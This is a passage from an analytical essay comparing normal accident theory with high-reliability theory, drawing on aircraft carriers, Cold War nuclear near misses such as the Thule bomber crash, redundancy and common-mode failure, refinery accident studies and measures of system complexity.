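The 1999 paper called the last process "underspecification of structures". Lichtner and Westbrook, in *Collective Mindfulness and Processes of Sensemaking*, list that term and "flexible decision structures" as alternatives to the name now in common use.

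Much of this is compatible with Perrow. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary by the Finnish transport agency Traficom, reports that staff at Diablo Canyon remind themselves that they have not yet experienced or deduced every way the plant could fail. Perrow says the same about complex systems in general and concludes that an accident will eventually happen. Weick and his co-authors instead conclude that people should keep looking for ways the system could fail.

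The five processes are hard to test. After almost any accident, an investigator can find a warning that somebody ignored or a diagnosis that somebody oversimplified, so the list can explain a failure afterwards without having predicted it. A fair test would have to score organizations on the five processes first and count their accidents later.

### Accident rates and the definition of high reliability

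Dulac and colleagues object that Roberts's original test, which requires tens of thousands of avoided catastrophes, excludes almost no organization. If every second counts as a chance to fail, a hazardous plant has 86,400 chances a day, so it could pass even with a fatal accident every day. They want researchers to compare accident rates for a particular activity over a common period. They say carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate but give no figure.

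Most available figures cover all naval aviation, including flights from land. The Navy lost almost 18 aircraft per 100,000 flight hours in the mid-1950s and 3.5 in 1987. Alkov (1987), in *Human Error Mishap Causation in Naval Aviation*, attributes the fall to better aircraft design, maintenance and training. Mehuron, in *New Flight Safety Record*, instead counts Class A mishaps, the most serious category. The Navy and Marine Corps had 7.3 of these per 100,000 hours in 1975 and 1.9 in 1997, while the rate for all the American services together fell from about 4.3 to about 1.5. Naval flying became much safer but remained somewhat more dangerous than the military average.

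*Naval Flight Deck Injuries* (1995) reports an average annual rate of 51 injuries per 100,000 landings on carrier decks from 1977 to 1986, and roughly 30 from 1987 to 1990. It attributes more than 90 per cent of injuries on naval flight decks to human causes. At the earlier rate, a typical deployment of 8,000 to 10,000 landings would result in four or five injuries. That rate is more than a hundred times the estimated rate of serious arresting-gear errors. Carriers seem to have been extremely reliable at certain well-rehearsed tasks but much less reliable at preventing injuries to sailors.

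Dulac and colleagues add that the researchers saw carriers only in peacetime, when the crew could put safety first and cancel flying in bad weather. As evidence that combat makes operations less safe, they cite the grounding of the Enterprise and the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes. Neither is a good example, since the Vincennes was a cruiser and the Enterprise ran aground off San Diego, possibly in part because the Navy had combined two exercises into one, according to Rochlin and colleagues. More recent evidence fits the argument better. Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight* reports that major accidents in Navy and Marine aviation nearly doubled in 2025, and that several incidents happened on the carrier Harry S. Truman during combat in the Red Sea. The accident total is still weak evidence about carriers, because it covers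 a single year and all aviation in both services.

In response, the researchers stopped defining high-reliability organizations by their accident records. Roberts points to criteria that Rochlin published in 1993. An organization qualifies if it must stay both safe and productive to be allowed to continue, cannot easily trade safety against output, and cannot learn its main task by trial and error because it might not survive its first error. It must also manage its technology in real time, and outsiders will notice and criticize any decline almost immediately. These criteria are much clearer, but they describe the demands on an organization, not how well it meets them. Finding an organization that fits them therefore does not count against Perrow unless somebody also shows that it has few serious accidents.

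### Were these systems tightly coupled?

A good safety record also counts against Perrow's theory only if the system is complex and tightly coupled. Dulac and colleagues argue that the systems in the Berkeley studies were neither. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and each flight into phases, limits what passes between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. The 1987 article makes a similar point in a footnote, which explains that controllers deliberately keep a wide safety margin through fixed rules such as five-mile spacing. Carriers in peacetime can delay or divert aircraft. On this reading, the Berkeley cases support Perrow, since he expected loosely coupled systems to be safer.

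It would be circular to call a system loosely coupled because it has few accidents. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) quotes at length a footnote in which Perrow admitted that he might have done this with air traffic control. The objection isn't circular for air traffic control, because anyone can check the sectors and the spacing without looking at the accident record. It is weaker for carriers, which, like the Snorre A platform, can go from loosely to tightly coupled within a day. A crew may be free to cancel tomorrow's flying, but it has very little slack while aircraft are landing in quick succession on a crowded deck.

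On complexity, Dulac and colleagues read too much into a 1991 statement by La Porte and Paula Consolini that these organizations work with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". Dulac and colleagues take this to mean perfect knowledge, which would rule out interactive complexity by definition. But in the same passage, La Porte and Consolini mention people's fear of being lulled into thinking they have prepared for everything. Their statement also concerns technical knowledge, and a crew can understand every machine on the ship and still be surprised by how the work fits together. According to the 1987 article, probably nobody in the Navy knows all the tasks involved.

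A milder version of the objection still holds. Good habits on a carrier deck don't prove that the same habits would be enough for the space shuttle. Carrier crews worked with physics that people understood, but NASA's engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and still could not fully explain it or stop it.

Rochlin (1989) accepted part of the point about slack. *The Case for Experiential Knowledge* acknowledges that all the organizations the group studied had put considerable effort into redundancy, spare resources and buffers, although Rochlin still called naval flight operations tightly coupled. If the organizations had built and maintained the slack themselves, it was part of their achievement. Weick and his co-authors go further. According to The Field Guide's summary, they hold that mindfulness itself helps people understand complexity and loosens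 tight coupling, because people can interrupt a technology and redirect it.

Both answers imply that technology alone does not determine how tightly coupled a system is. That qualifies Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable, in which coupling is a property of the system that care cannot remove. It also narrows the dispute, since both sides think that slack prevents accidents but differ over whether an organization can keep it for decades when someone else controls its budget. The shortened workup favours Perrow on this point. So does Rochlin's report that operators feared new automated equipment would take away their spare capacity and the small errors they learned from, leaving rarer but more serious ones.

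### Practice and written plans

Rochlin and colleagues write that no "armchair designer", even one with long service on carriers, could set out all the relationships between the tasks on a carrier, let alone their timing. Crews had built the system up piece by piece since the 1940s. Jets, the angled deck and new landing aids each forced them to relearn the work, which they could do only at sea. They wrote down little of what they learned. The manuals describe single tasks in detail but seldom explain how the tasks fit together, and the written rules largely record past mistakes, so they are more useful for learning what to avoid than what to do. Ships of the same class differ enough that a crew has to learn even how to park aircraft by trial and error.

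Someone reviewing a carrier's documents would therefore read about the parts but miss most of the interactions between them. Even a thorough review that found no problems could miss much of what keeps the deck safe.

For example, the builders of one new carrier had placed the model of the flight deck at right angles to the real deck, where it confused the handlers' sense of direction and blocked their officer's view from the only window. A careful reader of the drawings might have spotted this, but instead the first crew discovered that it could not park aircraft effectively. The fault was hard to find only because there were so many other things to check.

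Writing everything down in advance proved impractical too. ZOG, a computer system the Navy tried to install on the Carl Vinson, would have needed almost complete knowledge of the ship's operations to work as intended. The researchers judged this close to impossible without a special effort to collect the information. Modern computers could store and search far more than ZOG, but somebody would first have to observe and record what the crews knew, and much of it existed only as habit. The researchers also expected the Soviet Navy, then fitting out its first large carriers, to need several workups of two or three years each before it came near Western performance, and to lose lives while it learned.

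Carrier crews could rely on practice instead of a complete plan because they repeated the same operations thousands of times, began with one aircraft and added more, and could usually stop or recover when something went wrong. They could discover unforeseen interactions while the deck was still half empty. Anyone approving a plan can ask for something similar if the work can start small and pause between stages. A plan that must run once, at full scale, allows no such practice, so the carriers' record is little reason to trust it.

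## US nuclear weapons in the Cold War: the two theories compared on one record

Each theory had grown out of its own case, Three Mile Island or the aircraft carriers, so neither case offered a neutral test. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan worked out what each theory predicted about a single organization and checked the predictions against formerly classified records. He chose the American nuclear command, which had kept thousands of weapons ready for use for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion or an accidental war.

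### What each theory predicted

High-reliability theory, as Sagan presents it, is not naive about people. In a passage quoted by Understanding Society, he describes it as the belief that a well-designed organization can make up for familiar human weaknesses and so act more rationally than its members would alone. His main contrasts between the two theories were roughly these:

| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
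|---|---|---|
| **Leadership** | Leaders can make safety the priority and pay for it | Safety competes with other goals, and leaders may not know what happens below them |
| **Redundancy** | Backups make a reliable system out of unreliable parts | Backups add complexity, hide faults and encourage risk-taking |
| **Culture** | Shared training and discipline produce the right response without orders | Discipline cannot prepare people for events that nobody imagined |
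| **Learning** | Organizations learn from accidents, near misses and simulations | Blame, secrecy and poor reporting distort the lessons |

Sagan thought the nuclear command should be an unusually favourable case for high-reliability theory. Its leaders knew that one mistake could kill millions, and they had money for several layers of warning and control. Its staff were disciplined, lived apart from civilian society and trained constantly. If serious safety problems turned up even here, they would be strong evidence for Perrow's theory.

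The system also had the properties that Perrow's theory requires, while it is doubtful that the carriers did. Paul Bracken, a political scientist quoted by the Council for a Livable World, describes nuclear warning and command as tightly coupled, and officers had only minutes to judge a warning.

The test was less favourable to high-reliability theory than Sagan supposed, though, in two respects. Carrier crews learned by landing aircraft hundreds of thousands of times, but nobody can practise a nuclear war. Outsiders could also see very little of what the nuclear command did, and Rochlin later included outside scrutiny among the conditions that define a high-reliability organization.

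### The bomber over Thule

The US Air Force had an early-warning radar at Thule, in north-west Greenland, because Soviet missiles aimed at North America would have flown over the island. If headquarters lost contact with the radar, the cause might be a broken telephone line or an attack that had destroyed the station. From 1961, Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, kept a B-52 circling overhead so that its crew could report which it was. The aircraft, which carried four hydrogen bombs, came from SAC's airborne alert, a force that stayed in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack could not destroy it on the ground.

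This safeguard worked at least once. On 24 November 1961, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), SAC headquarters in Nebraska lost contact with Thule. An officer telephoned NORAD, the air defence command in Colorado, but that line was dead too. Two such failures at once seemed too unlikely to be chance, so SAC ordered its whole alert force to prepare for take-off. The bomber over Thule then radioed the radar station and confirmed that nothing had happened. The telephone company had promised separate circuits, but the Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* reports that they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. This common-mode failure alarmed the officers because they believed the lines were independent.

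On 21 January 1968 the bomber on watch had seven men aboard, including Major Alfred D'Amario, a spare pilot who was there so the others could rest. The Air Force's own account, USAF Nuclear Safety's *Project Crested Ice* (1970), reports that the aircraft had passed all its inspections and that a later check of the records found no sign of bad maintenance. Before take-off D'Amario had put three foam cushions on a heating vent below a seat on the lower deck. About five hours into the flight he took over the copilot's seat. The cabin was cold, so he opened a valve to draw in hot air from the engines. *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026) explains that a faulty heater failed to cool that air properly before it reached the cabin, and the cushions caught fire.

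A crew member smelled burning rubber. The navigator searched the lower deck twice before he moved a metal box and found flames. He emptied both fire extinguishers but couldn't put the fire out. The captain asked Thule for permission to land, but smoke soon hid the instruments and the electrical power failed. The crew stayed aboard until they were over the lights of the base, then bailed out. Six survived. The regular copilot, Leonard Svitenko, had given up his ejection seat to D'Amario and died trying to escape through a lower hatch.

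The abandoned bomber flew on north, turned, and hit the sea ice about seven and a half miles west of the base, 17 minutes after the distress call. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice. A government scientist who visited the site noted in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Trip to Thule Greenland* (1969) that nobody found fission products there, so there had been no nuclear explosion.

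Scientific American attributes the crash to human error because of the cushions. The Air Force's account says D'Amario followed approved procedure with the heating and doesn't mention the cushions. Each explanation is incomplete. The cushions would probably have done no harm if the heater had worked, and the hot air might have caused only discomfort if the vent had been clear. An inspector could have passed every part of the aircraft and still missed the combination. The omission also fits Perrow's prediction about learning, because the account appeared in a magazine for officers responsible for nuclear safety, although they may have learned about the cushions some other way.

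Sagan was most interested in what would have happened if the bomber had crashed on the base. SAC could have lost, at the same moment, the radar and the aircraft it relied on to explain such a loss. To headquarters this would have looked very much like the start of a Soviet attack, especially if there had been a nuclear explosion, though the design of the bombs made that very unlikely. The planners had thought of the bomber as an observer that would prevent a false warning, and had not allowed for the chance that its crash could cause one.

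A crash on the base would still have been unlikely to start a war. The distress call gave the base 17 minutes to tell headquarters that a bomber was in trouble, and other warning stations would have detected no missiles. But if the bomber had failed suddenly in the air, the base would have had no time to warn headquarters.

The history of the flights also counts against the high-reliability predictions about leadership and learning. In 1966 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed ending the airborne alert, partly because the radars were now fully working and missiles had made the bombers less necessary. In the same year a B-52 carrying hydrogen bombs crashed at Palomares in Spain. SAC and the military chiefs resisted the proposal, and a compromise left four bombers a day in the air. SAC went on sending one of them to Thule. It did not tell the civilian authorities, who it believed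 had no need to know, so they could not have spotted the danger. The United States ended the airborne alert the day after the Thule crash.

### A test tape during the Cuban missile crisis

Just before nine in the morning on 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported to NORAD that an attack was under way and a missile would strike near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. NORAD alerted its whole command. No explosion followed. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, drawing on Sagan, the station had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon, and the operators confused the two.

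Two checks should have caught the mistake. Other radars were supposed to cover the same area, but they were not operating. Another facility normally told the operators when to expect a satellite, but it had been reassigned because of the crisis. So the crisis weakened the checks when a false alarm was most dangerous. Someone reviewing the warning system on paper would have counted both checks as protection.

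Seventeen years later, on 9 November 1979, a technician at NORAD put a training tape of a large Soviet attack into a computer that was in live use. Missile crews went to their highest state of alert and bombers prepared to take off. After six minutes the satellites had still shown no sign of an attack, and officials decided that no immediate action was necessary. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote afterwards that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. This error differed in detail from the 1962 error and happened at a different place, but both times people mistook a simulated attack for a real one. An organization that learned well from its near misses should have guarded against a repeat.

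### When an extra safeguard adds risk

The Fermi reactor accident is a simpler example of a safety device that caused the harm it was meant to limit. The plant used liquid sodium as its coolant. Late in the design, somebody worried that molten fuel from an accident might collect at the bottom of the reactor and restart the nuclear reaction. The builders therefore installed six metal guides to spread the molten fuel out, and covered each with a thin zirconium liner to protect it from the heat (Lochbaum 2016, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*). Two of the liners came loose, and the flowing sodium carried them up against the core, where they blocked the coolant, and on 5 October 1966 two fuel elements partly melted. Instruments had shown unusually high temperatures in June and August, but the staff suspected the instruments were wrong.

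Lochbaum argues that the designers could have avoided the accident by asking what would happen if a liner broke loose. If so, they could have foreseen the interaction. The reviewers seem to have checked whether the guides would help in a meltdown but not what else they might do. The plant later removed the guides because they had no useful safety function, and the reactor restarted years later.

An invented example shows how this kind of risk limits the number of safeguards worth having. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs, and each of *n* safeguards fails to stop it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Each safeguard can also cause an accident by itself, with probability *c*. The chance that all of them fail is *p*ⁿ, and as long as *c* is small, the chance that one of them causes an accident is about *nc*. The total risk is therefore about *p*ⁿ + *nc*. With *p* = 0.1 and *c* =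 0.005, it works out as follows:

| Safeguards | All fail (*p*ⁿ) | One causes an accident (*nc*) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The second safeguard removes most of the risk and the third removes a little more, but the fourth raises the risk back to about what it was with two. Adding one more safeguard to *n* existing ones helps only if the risk it removes, *p*ⁿ(1 − *p*), is greater than *c*. The best number of safeguards therefore depends heavily on *c*, and would be five if *c* were a hundred times smaller.

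The example also assumes that the fault occurs. If it occurs only one time in ten while the safeguards run all the time, the first term shrinks to a tenth and the best number of safeguards falls to two. This is closer to Thule, where an attack was unlikely but a bomber was in the air every day.

Nobody could have given SAC a reliable value for *c*, because it depended on accidents that had hardly ever happened. Reviewers cannot use the calculation to decide how many safeguards to have, but it does show that they need to examine what each safeguard could set off as well as count them.

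### Shared causes and shared responsibility

Sagan returned to the subject after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the obvious response was to put more guards at nuclear sites. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) warned that adding guards could reduce security. One of its examples, reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, is the number of engines on a jumbo jet. An extra engine can keep the aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also explode or start a fire that destroys all the engines. Boeing put two engines on its 777 after an analysis of this kind.

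When an extra engine explodes, the added part itself creates a common-mode failure. Other common causes exist before any part is added, as with the relay station in Colorado, and adding parts then does little good. In the invented example, suppose that one in ten of each safeguard's failures came from a cause that disabled every safeguard. The chance of losing them all could then never fall below 0.01, however many were added. Adding AI reviewers likewise does little good if they share the same errors.

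People, unlike machines, know when they have backups, and they tend to take less care when others are responsible for the same task. Sagan calls this "social shirking." Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects it is why more than 100 reviewers missed switches apparently installed upside down in NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed on its return to Earth. He may be right, but the reviewers could also have relied on the same faulty information, which would be a common-mode failure.

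Sagan illustrated shirking with a model in which a single guard is 75 per cent effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one successful guard is enough, two guards give about 84 per cent protection, four give 76 per cent, and six give none. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) showed that these results depend heavily on how the loss of effectiveness is modelled. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level, protection rises to about 92 per cent with five guards and then declines slowly. If the reduction is only 5 per cent, protection approaches 100 per cent. Bunn also pointed out that guards who expect to be overwhelmed may run away, so a larger force could make each guard more effective. Nobody had published data showing which assumption was right, so he proposed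 testing them with mock attacks.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, modeled Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation of a guard force. Common-mode failure, here meaning guards secretly working for the attackers, reduced security as the force grew. Shirking wasted effort and made this problem worse. The simulation shows that Sagan's reasoning is consistent, but uses no data from real guards.

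Sagan's third mechanism was overcompensation, in which people take bigger risks because they trust the backup. He applied it to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters worried about the cold, and four senior managers there at first supported a delay. According to Sagan, all four changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that there was a second O-ring behind the first. But both rings were equally cold. The sociologist Diane Vaughan instead emphasizes rules and habits that had led NASA to accept growing risks, and the two explanations are compatible.

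### The 1994 exchange

In a 1994 exchange about Sagan's book in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management*, La Porte objected that Sagan had attacked a straw man. He said the Berkeley group had described how a few organizations achieved unusual reliability, but had never claimed that good management could prevent every accident or that other organizations would become safe by copying the same features. He and Rochlin did not accept that their work and Perrow's were rival theories of the same thing.

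This fairly describes what the group had set out to do. But if the group does not claim that the features found on carriers are enough for safety, their presence elsewhere gives an approver only limited reassurance.

Perrow was delighted with the book and wrote that Sagan had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity". He particularly welcomed its attention to power and interests. His own theory had concentrated on the structure of systems, whereas Sagan showed groups within the military protecting their missions and reputations, as SAC did when it defended the airborne alert. Sagan replied that any theory of reliability needs this political element, because the people who run a hazardous system may not want what is safest.

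The sharpest disagreement was about near misses. La Porte and Rochlin saw decades without an accidental detonation as an achievement that needed explaining, and thought an error caught in time could show that the organization was able to recover. Sagan and Perrow saw near misses as evidence of how close the system had come to disaster. Sagan did not deny the achievement. In a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he concludes that the nuclear command performed worse than people knew but "with more success than we should have reasonably expected".

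The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The United States and the Soviet Union faced each other with nuclear weapons for about 42 years. If the chance of an accidental war had been 2 per cent each year, the chance of avoiding one for the whole period would still have been 43 per cent. Even at 7 per cent a year, it would have been about 5 per cent. The record is also biased, because after a large enough nuclear war there might be nobody left to study it.

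Much of the evidence therefore has to come from near misses, and the useful detail is what stopped each one. In November 1961 the bomber over Thule did the job SAC had given it, which supports La Porte and Rochlin. At Moorestown the planned checks were missing, and the alarm ended because no bomb had exploded at Tampa. At Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961, a bomber broke up and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and five of the six safety devices on one of them failed. The sixth held, but if the devices had been independent and very reliable, five failures in one crash would have been almost impossible. The event is better evidence that a single crash could defeat most of them together than that redundancy worked. On the whole these cases favour Sagan, although he was looking for failures, and errors that crews corrected quietly were less likely to leave a record.

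### Removing a hazard instead of guarding against it

Sagan's evidence supports Perrow's warning about redundancy, but the engineer Nancy Leveson denies that it supports Perrow's pessimism. Leveson, Dulac and their colleagues call his argument about redundancy "very compelling" and also cite Fermi. But they rank redundancy and added protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make something safe. The alternatives they prefer, such as simplifying or decoupling the system, need not add complexity. For example, a plug that fits only the right socket prevents a wiring mistake without an extra inspector or alarm.

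The changes that followed the accidents fit this argument well, and none required anyone to predict what would cause the next one. Taking the guides out of the Fermi reactor made it simpler and removed the hazard the liners had created. Ending the airborne alert meant that bombers on routine patrol could no longer crash with hydrogen bombs aboard. After Thule, weapons designers developed explosives that are less likely to go off in a crash.

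Safety changes can have drawbacks besides expense. Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept bombers in the air because aircraft on the ground were vulnerable to a surprise attack, and grounding them gave up some of that protection. Political leaders wanted weapons that would always work when ordered and never go off otherwise, but a change that serves one of these goals often hurts the other. Leveson and her co-authors accept that engineers cannot decide such trade-offs alone. Perrow would add that organizations tend to favour performance, as SAC did until 1968.

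The bombers that stopped flying stayed armed on runways, ready to leave within 15 minutes, until President George H. W. Bush took them off alert in 1991 and moved their weapons into storage. By 2015 they needed up to 24 hours to prepare, so a six-minute false alarm like the one in 1979 would end long before any could take off. American and Russian land-based missiles, which nobody can call back once they are fired, remained ready to launch within minutes.

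## Oil refineries: attempts to measure complexity and coupling

Sagan's comparison covered a single organization and depended on how he read its records. A statistical test would need many similar systems that differ in complexity and coupling, with an accident count for each. Frederick Wolf of Pacific Lutheran University described such a test in the oil industry in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). He noted that researchers had done very few tests of any kind since Perrow's book came out in 1984.

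### Why the theory is hard to test

Normal accident theory concerns system accidents, which are too rare to compare directly across refineries. Suppose a simple refinery has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a system accident each year and a complex one has double that chance. A researcher who followed 35 of each for five years would have a 59 per cent chance of seeing no system accident in either group.

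Researchers also have to decide which systems are complex. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), complained that Perrow's concepts are so ill-defined that it is unclear what the theory covers. SINTEF gives offshore oil platforms as an example. Most people would call a working platform tightly coupled, but opinions differ on its complexity. Someone could argue that a well is little more than a lined hole in the ground and that the pipes and valves above it interact in foreseeable ways, which would put the platform in the same cell of Perrow's chart as a dam. SINTEF rates Snorre A as more complex because of how its blow-out unfolded. That may well be right, but a complexity rating revised because of an accident cannot be used as evidence that complexity predicts accidents.

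The label "normal accident" is just as flexible. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that whether an accident counts as normal depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. Three Mile Island was a normal accident if the system was only the plant and its crew, but not if it also included the manufacturer, whose engineers knew of the danger. Perrow likewise first treated Fukushima as an example of the theory, then changed his mind and treated it as an exception. The article still recommends teaching the theory, even if it is a truism, because people keep building dangerous systems as if it were false. That is a good reason to use the theory as a warning, but it doesn't make the theory testable.

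Hopkins also objected that the theory applied to only a very small category of accidents and was wrong in some crucial respects. SINTEF cites his point that most recent major accidents did not come from the clash between central control and local discretion that Perrow described. Hopkins argued that attempts to expand the theory with ideas about interest groups and power, which Perrow had welcomed in Sagan's book, ended up replacing it. The expanded theory would be harder to test, because it could explain almost any accident by the system's structure or its politics.

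Hopkins judged the theory of very limited use for policy. That criticism would be much weaker if someone could measure complexity and coupling in advance, because a regulator could then ask a company to reduce them.

### Wolf's refineries

Refineries suit a statistical test because they are numerous, do similar work, and have small accidents often enough to provide data. American companies must notify the authorities when they release more than a set quantity of a hazardous substance, and Wolf used reported accidental releases to measure reliability.

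His doctoral dissertation, completed in 2000, covered 36 refineries between 1992 and 1997. Wolf treated each refinery as a set of processes joined by pipes. At certain points, which he called nodes, operators monitor and control parameters such as flow, pressure and temperature. His index of complexity is the largest number of states the whole refinery could be in. To calculate it, he multiplied together the number of possible states of every parameter at every node:

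*C* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Here *n* is the number of parameters and each *q* is the number of states one parameter can take. If every parameter can be low, normal or high, a plant with 10 parameters has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible states, and a plant with 20 has about 3.5 billion.

Wolf judged coupling by the type of manufacturing process. He classed continuous processes as more tightly coupled than batch and semi-continuous ones, because the steps in a continuous process follow a fixed order and timing with little slack. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, reports that Wolf found more accidental releases, fires and explosions at refineries with high complexity and tight coupling.

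Perrow's theory predicts this result, but differences in refinery size could also produce it. If each parameter has the same number of states, Wolf's index ranks refineries in the same order as a count of their parameters, which depends largely on size. A bigger refinery has more seals, valves and pipes that can leak, so it would have more releases even if no two faults ever interacted. The index also doesn't account for how the parts are connected. Twenty gauges on twenty separate tanks would score the same as twenty gauges on one intricate unit.

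Age could mislead in a similar way, since an old refinery may have both worn equipment and decades of added processes. Uneven reporting could also mislead, if some companies report small releases more faithfully than others. A convincing test would compare refineries of similar size and age and check whether complexity does more harm where coupling is tight, because Perrow's claim is about the combination. Wolf and Sampson reported evidence of such an interaction in 2007.

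Releases are also an imperfect measure of system accidents, which Perrow himself estimated to be a small minority of reported events. Most releases probably come from a single failure, such as a corroded pipe, so Wolf's results may reflect how often parts fail more than how often failures combine. He had little choice but to count releases, because the accidents that matter most to the theory are too rare to use instead.

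In a later study, *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) examined 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship between a refinery's resources and its accidental releases (*p* = 0.01). He suggested that tight coupling may come from managers' decisions under budget pressure as well as from the process itself. His explanation implies that refineries with less to spend had more releases.

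A related paper on a sample of the same size and period, *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, found the relationship while controlling for complexity and coupling. This counts slightly against Wolf's explanation, because if a lack of money causes releases by tightening the coupling, controlling for coupling should remove much of the effect. Perhaps the measure missed the coupling that budgets create, such as when a refinery can't afford an extra storage tank. Or perhaps poorer refineries spend less on maintenance.

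The finding about resources fits Babcock & Wilcox's choice of reactor design and the Navy's shortened workup, which both saved money and left less margin for error. The finding doesn't favour either theory, since slack prevents accidents according to both.

None of the refinery studies could show that accidents are inevitable. They compare accident rates over about five years, and even if complex plants have a higher rate, some of them could still run safely for as long as they are needed. The studies do make it harder to dismiss complexity and coupling as labels that people attach after a disaster.

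### A laboratory test of complexity

John Sammarco, an engineer at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, wanted to measure a system's complexity before it was built. He worked on mine safety, and computer-controlled mining machines had moved unexpectedly, sometimes injuring or killing people. From 1995 to 2001, authorities reported 11 computer-related incidents in American mines and 71 in Australian ones.

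He drew a system's written requirements as a graph. Each point stands for a variable, such as a sensor reading or the state of a lamp, and each arrow shows that one variable depends on another. He then proposed 15 measures to represent three of Perrow's marks of complexity: interconnection, common-mode connections and multiple controls that can affect one another. Some were simple counts, such as the number of arrows leaving a point, which shows how many variables share it as a cause, and the number entering, which shows how many variables control it.

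Another measure, cyclomatic complexity, depends on how the points in the graph are connected, unlike Wolf's index. It counts the independent paths through the graph, and equals the number of arrows minus the number of points, plus two. Four points in a line have three arrows, so the complexity is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. If instead the first point feeds the other three, the second feeds the third, the fourth and itself, and the third feeds the fourth, there are seven arrows and the complexity is 7 − 4 + 2 = 5.

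Sammarco tested the measures on a simulated office lighting control system with a motion detector, a daylight sensor, manual switches and automatic settings for occupied and empty rooms. Thirty-two volunteers from his institute, most of them in technical jobs, did three tasks, each in a simpler and a more complex version. Half did them in one order and half in another. After every task they rated from 1 to 5 how predictable the system was, how well they could observe its state, and how easy it was to use. Sammarco combined these ratings with observers' notes. He dropped four people who had given nearly everything top marks even though the observers saw them struggling.

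Median predictability scores were 2.4 to 2.6 for the complex versions and 4.4 to 5.0 for the simple ones. The gap was smaller for observability, with medians of 3.8 to 4.1 against 4.4 to 5.0. People could apparently see fairly well what the complex versions were doing but found it hard to tell what they would do next. Five of the 15 measures met Sammarco's threshold for a correlation with the scores. The strongest correlation was 0.54, where 1 would be perfect, for a version of cyclomatic complexity.

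These scores measure how predictable the system seemed. Sammarco didn't ask people to forecast its behaviour and then count their mistakes, so the scores may differ greatly from how predictable it actually was. The crew at Three Mile Island thought a relief valve had closed because a light had gone out, but the valve was stuck open. A system that wrongly seems clear may be more dangerous than one that seems confusing, because confusion at least puts people on their guard.

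The experiment was also small, with only six combinations of task and version, which is very few for working out which of 15 measures matter. Sammarco acknowledged that he had studied one system and a fairly uniform group of people, and that nobody could predict outcomes from the measures alone. Still, he showed that it is possible to calculate a measure of complexity from a document. The same method could work for a plan if its author states which steps depend on which.

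### Counting the interactions in a plan

A reviewer who wants to go beyond a single score and examine the interactions themselves soon runs out of time. The number of groups of *k* steps in a plan of *n* steps is *n*! / (*k*!(*n* − *k*)!). For a plan of 40 steps, and one twice as long, this gives:

| Size of group | Groups among 40 steps | Time at five minutes each | Groups among 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
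| Two | 780 | 65 hours | 3,160 |
| Three | 9,880 | 823 hours | 82,160 |
| Four | 91,390 | 7,616 hours | 1,581,580 |

One person could check the pairs in under two working weeks. The triples would take about five months, and the groups of four more than three and a half years. Doubling the length of the plan multiplies the number of pairs by about four, triples by eight and groups of four by 17. Checking would take even longer if each step could go wrong in more than one way or if the order of failures mattered, since three steps can fail in six different orders.

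Most of these groups are harmless, so a reviewer could save a great deal of time by checking only steps that the plan connects, which a graph like Sammarco's would show. But this may miss exactly the interactions that worried Perrow, whose theory is largely about connections that nobody included in the plan. On the Dauntless Colocotronis, for example, oil reached the engine room from a cargo tank that had no working connection with the engines.

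### How many conditions a failure needs

The count would matter less if harmful combinations nearly always involved only a few conditions, and there is good evidence that they do in software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined 329 error reports from a large data system under development at NASA to find how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. They also compared the reports with earlier studies. In a typical two-condition example from NASA (2012), a device failed when its altitude adjustment was zero and its flow was below 2.2 litres a minute.

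In 109 recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of settings would have caught 97 per cent of the flaws, and no flaw needed more than four conditions to trigger it. For early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of the failures, and none needed more than six. The NASA system fitted the same pattern. *Our Research Program*, published by NIST, the American standards institute where Kuhn works, later reported a maximum of six conditions across thousands of failure reports.

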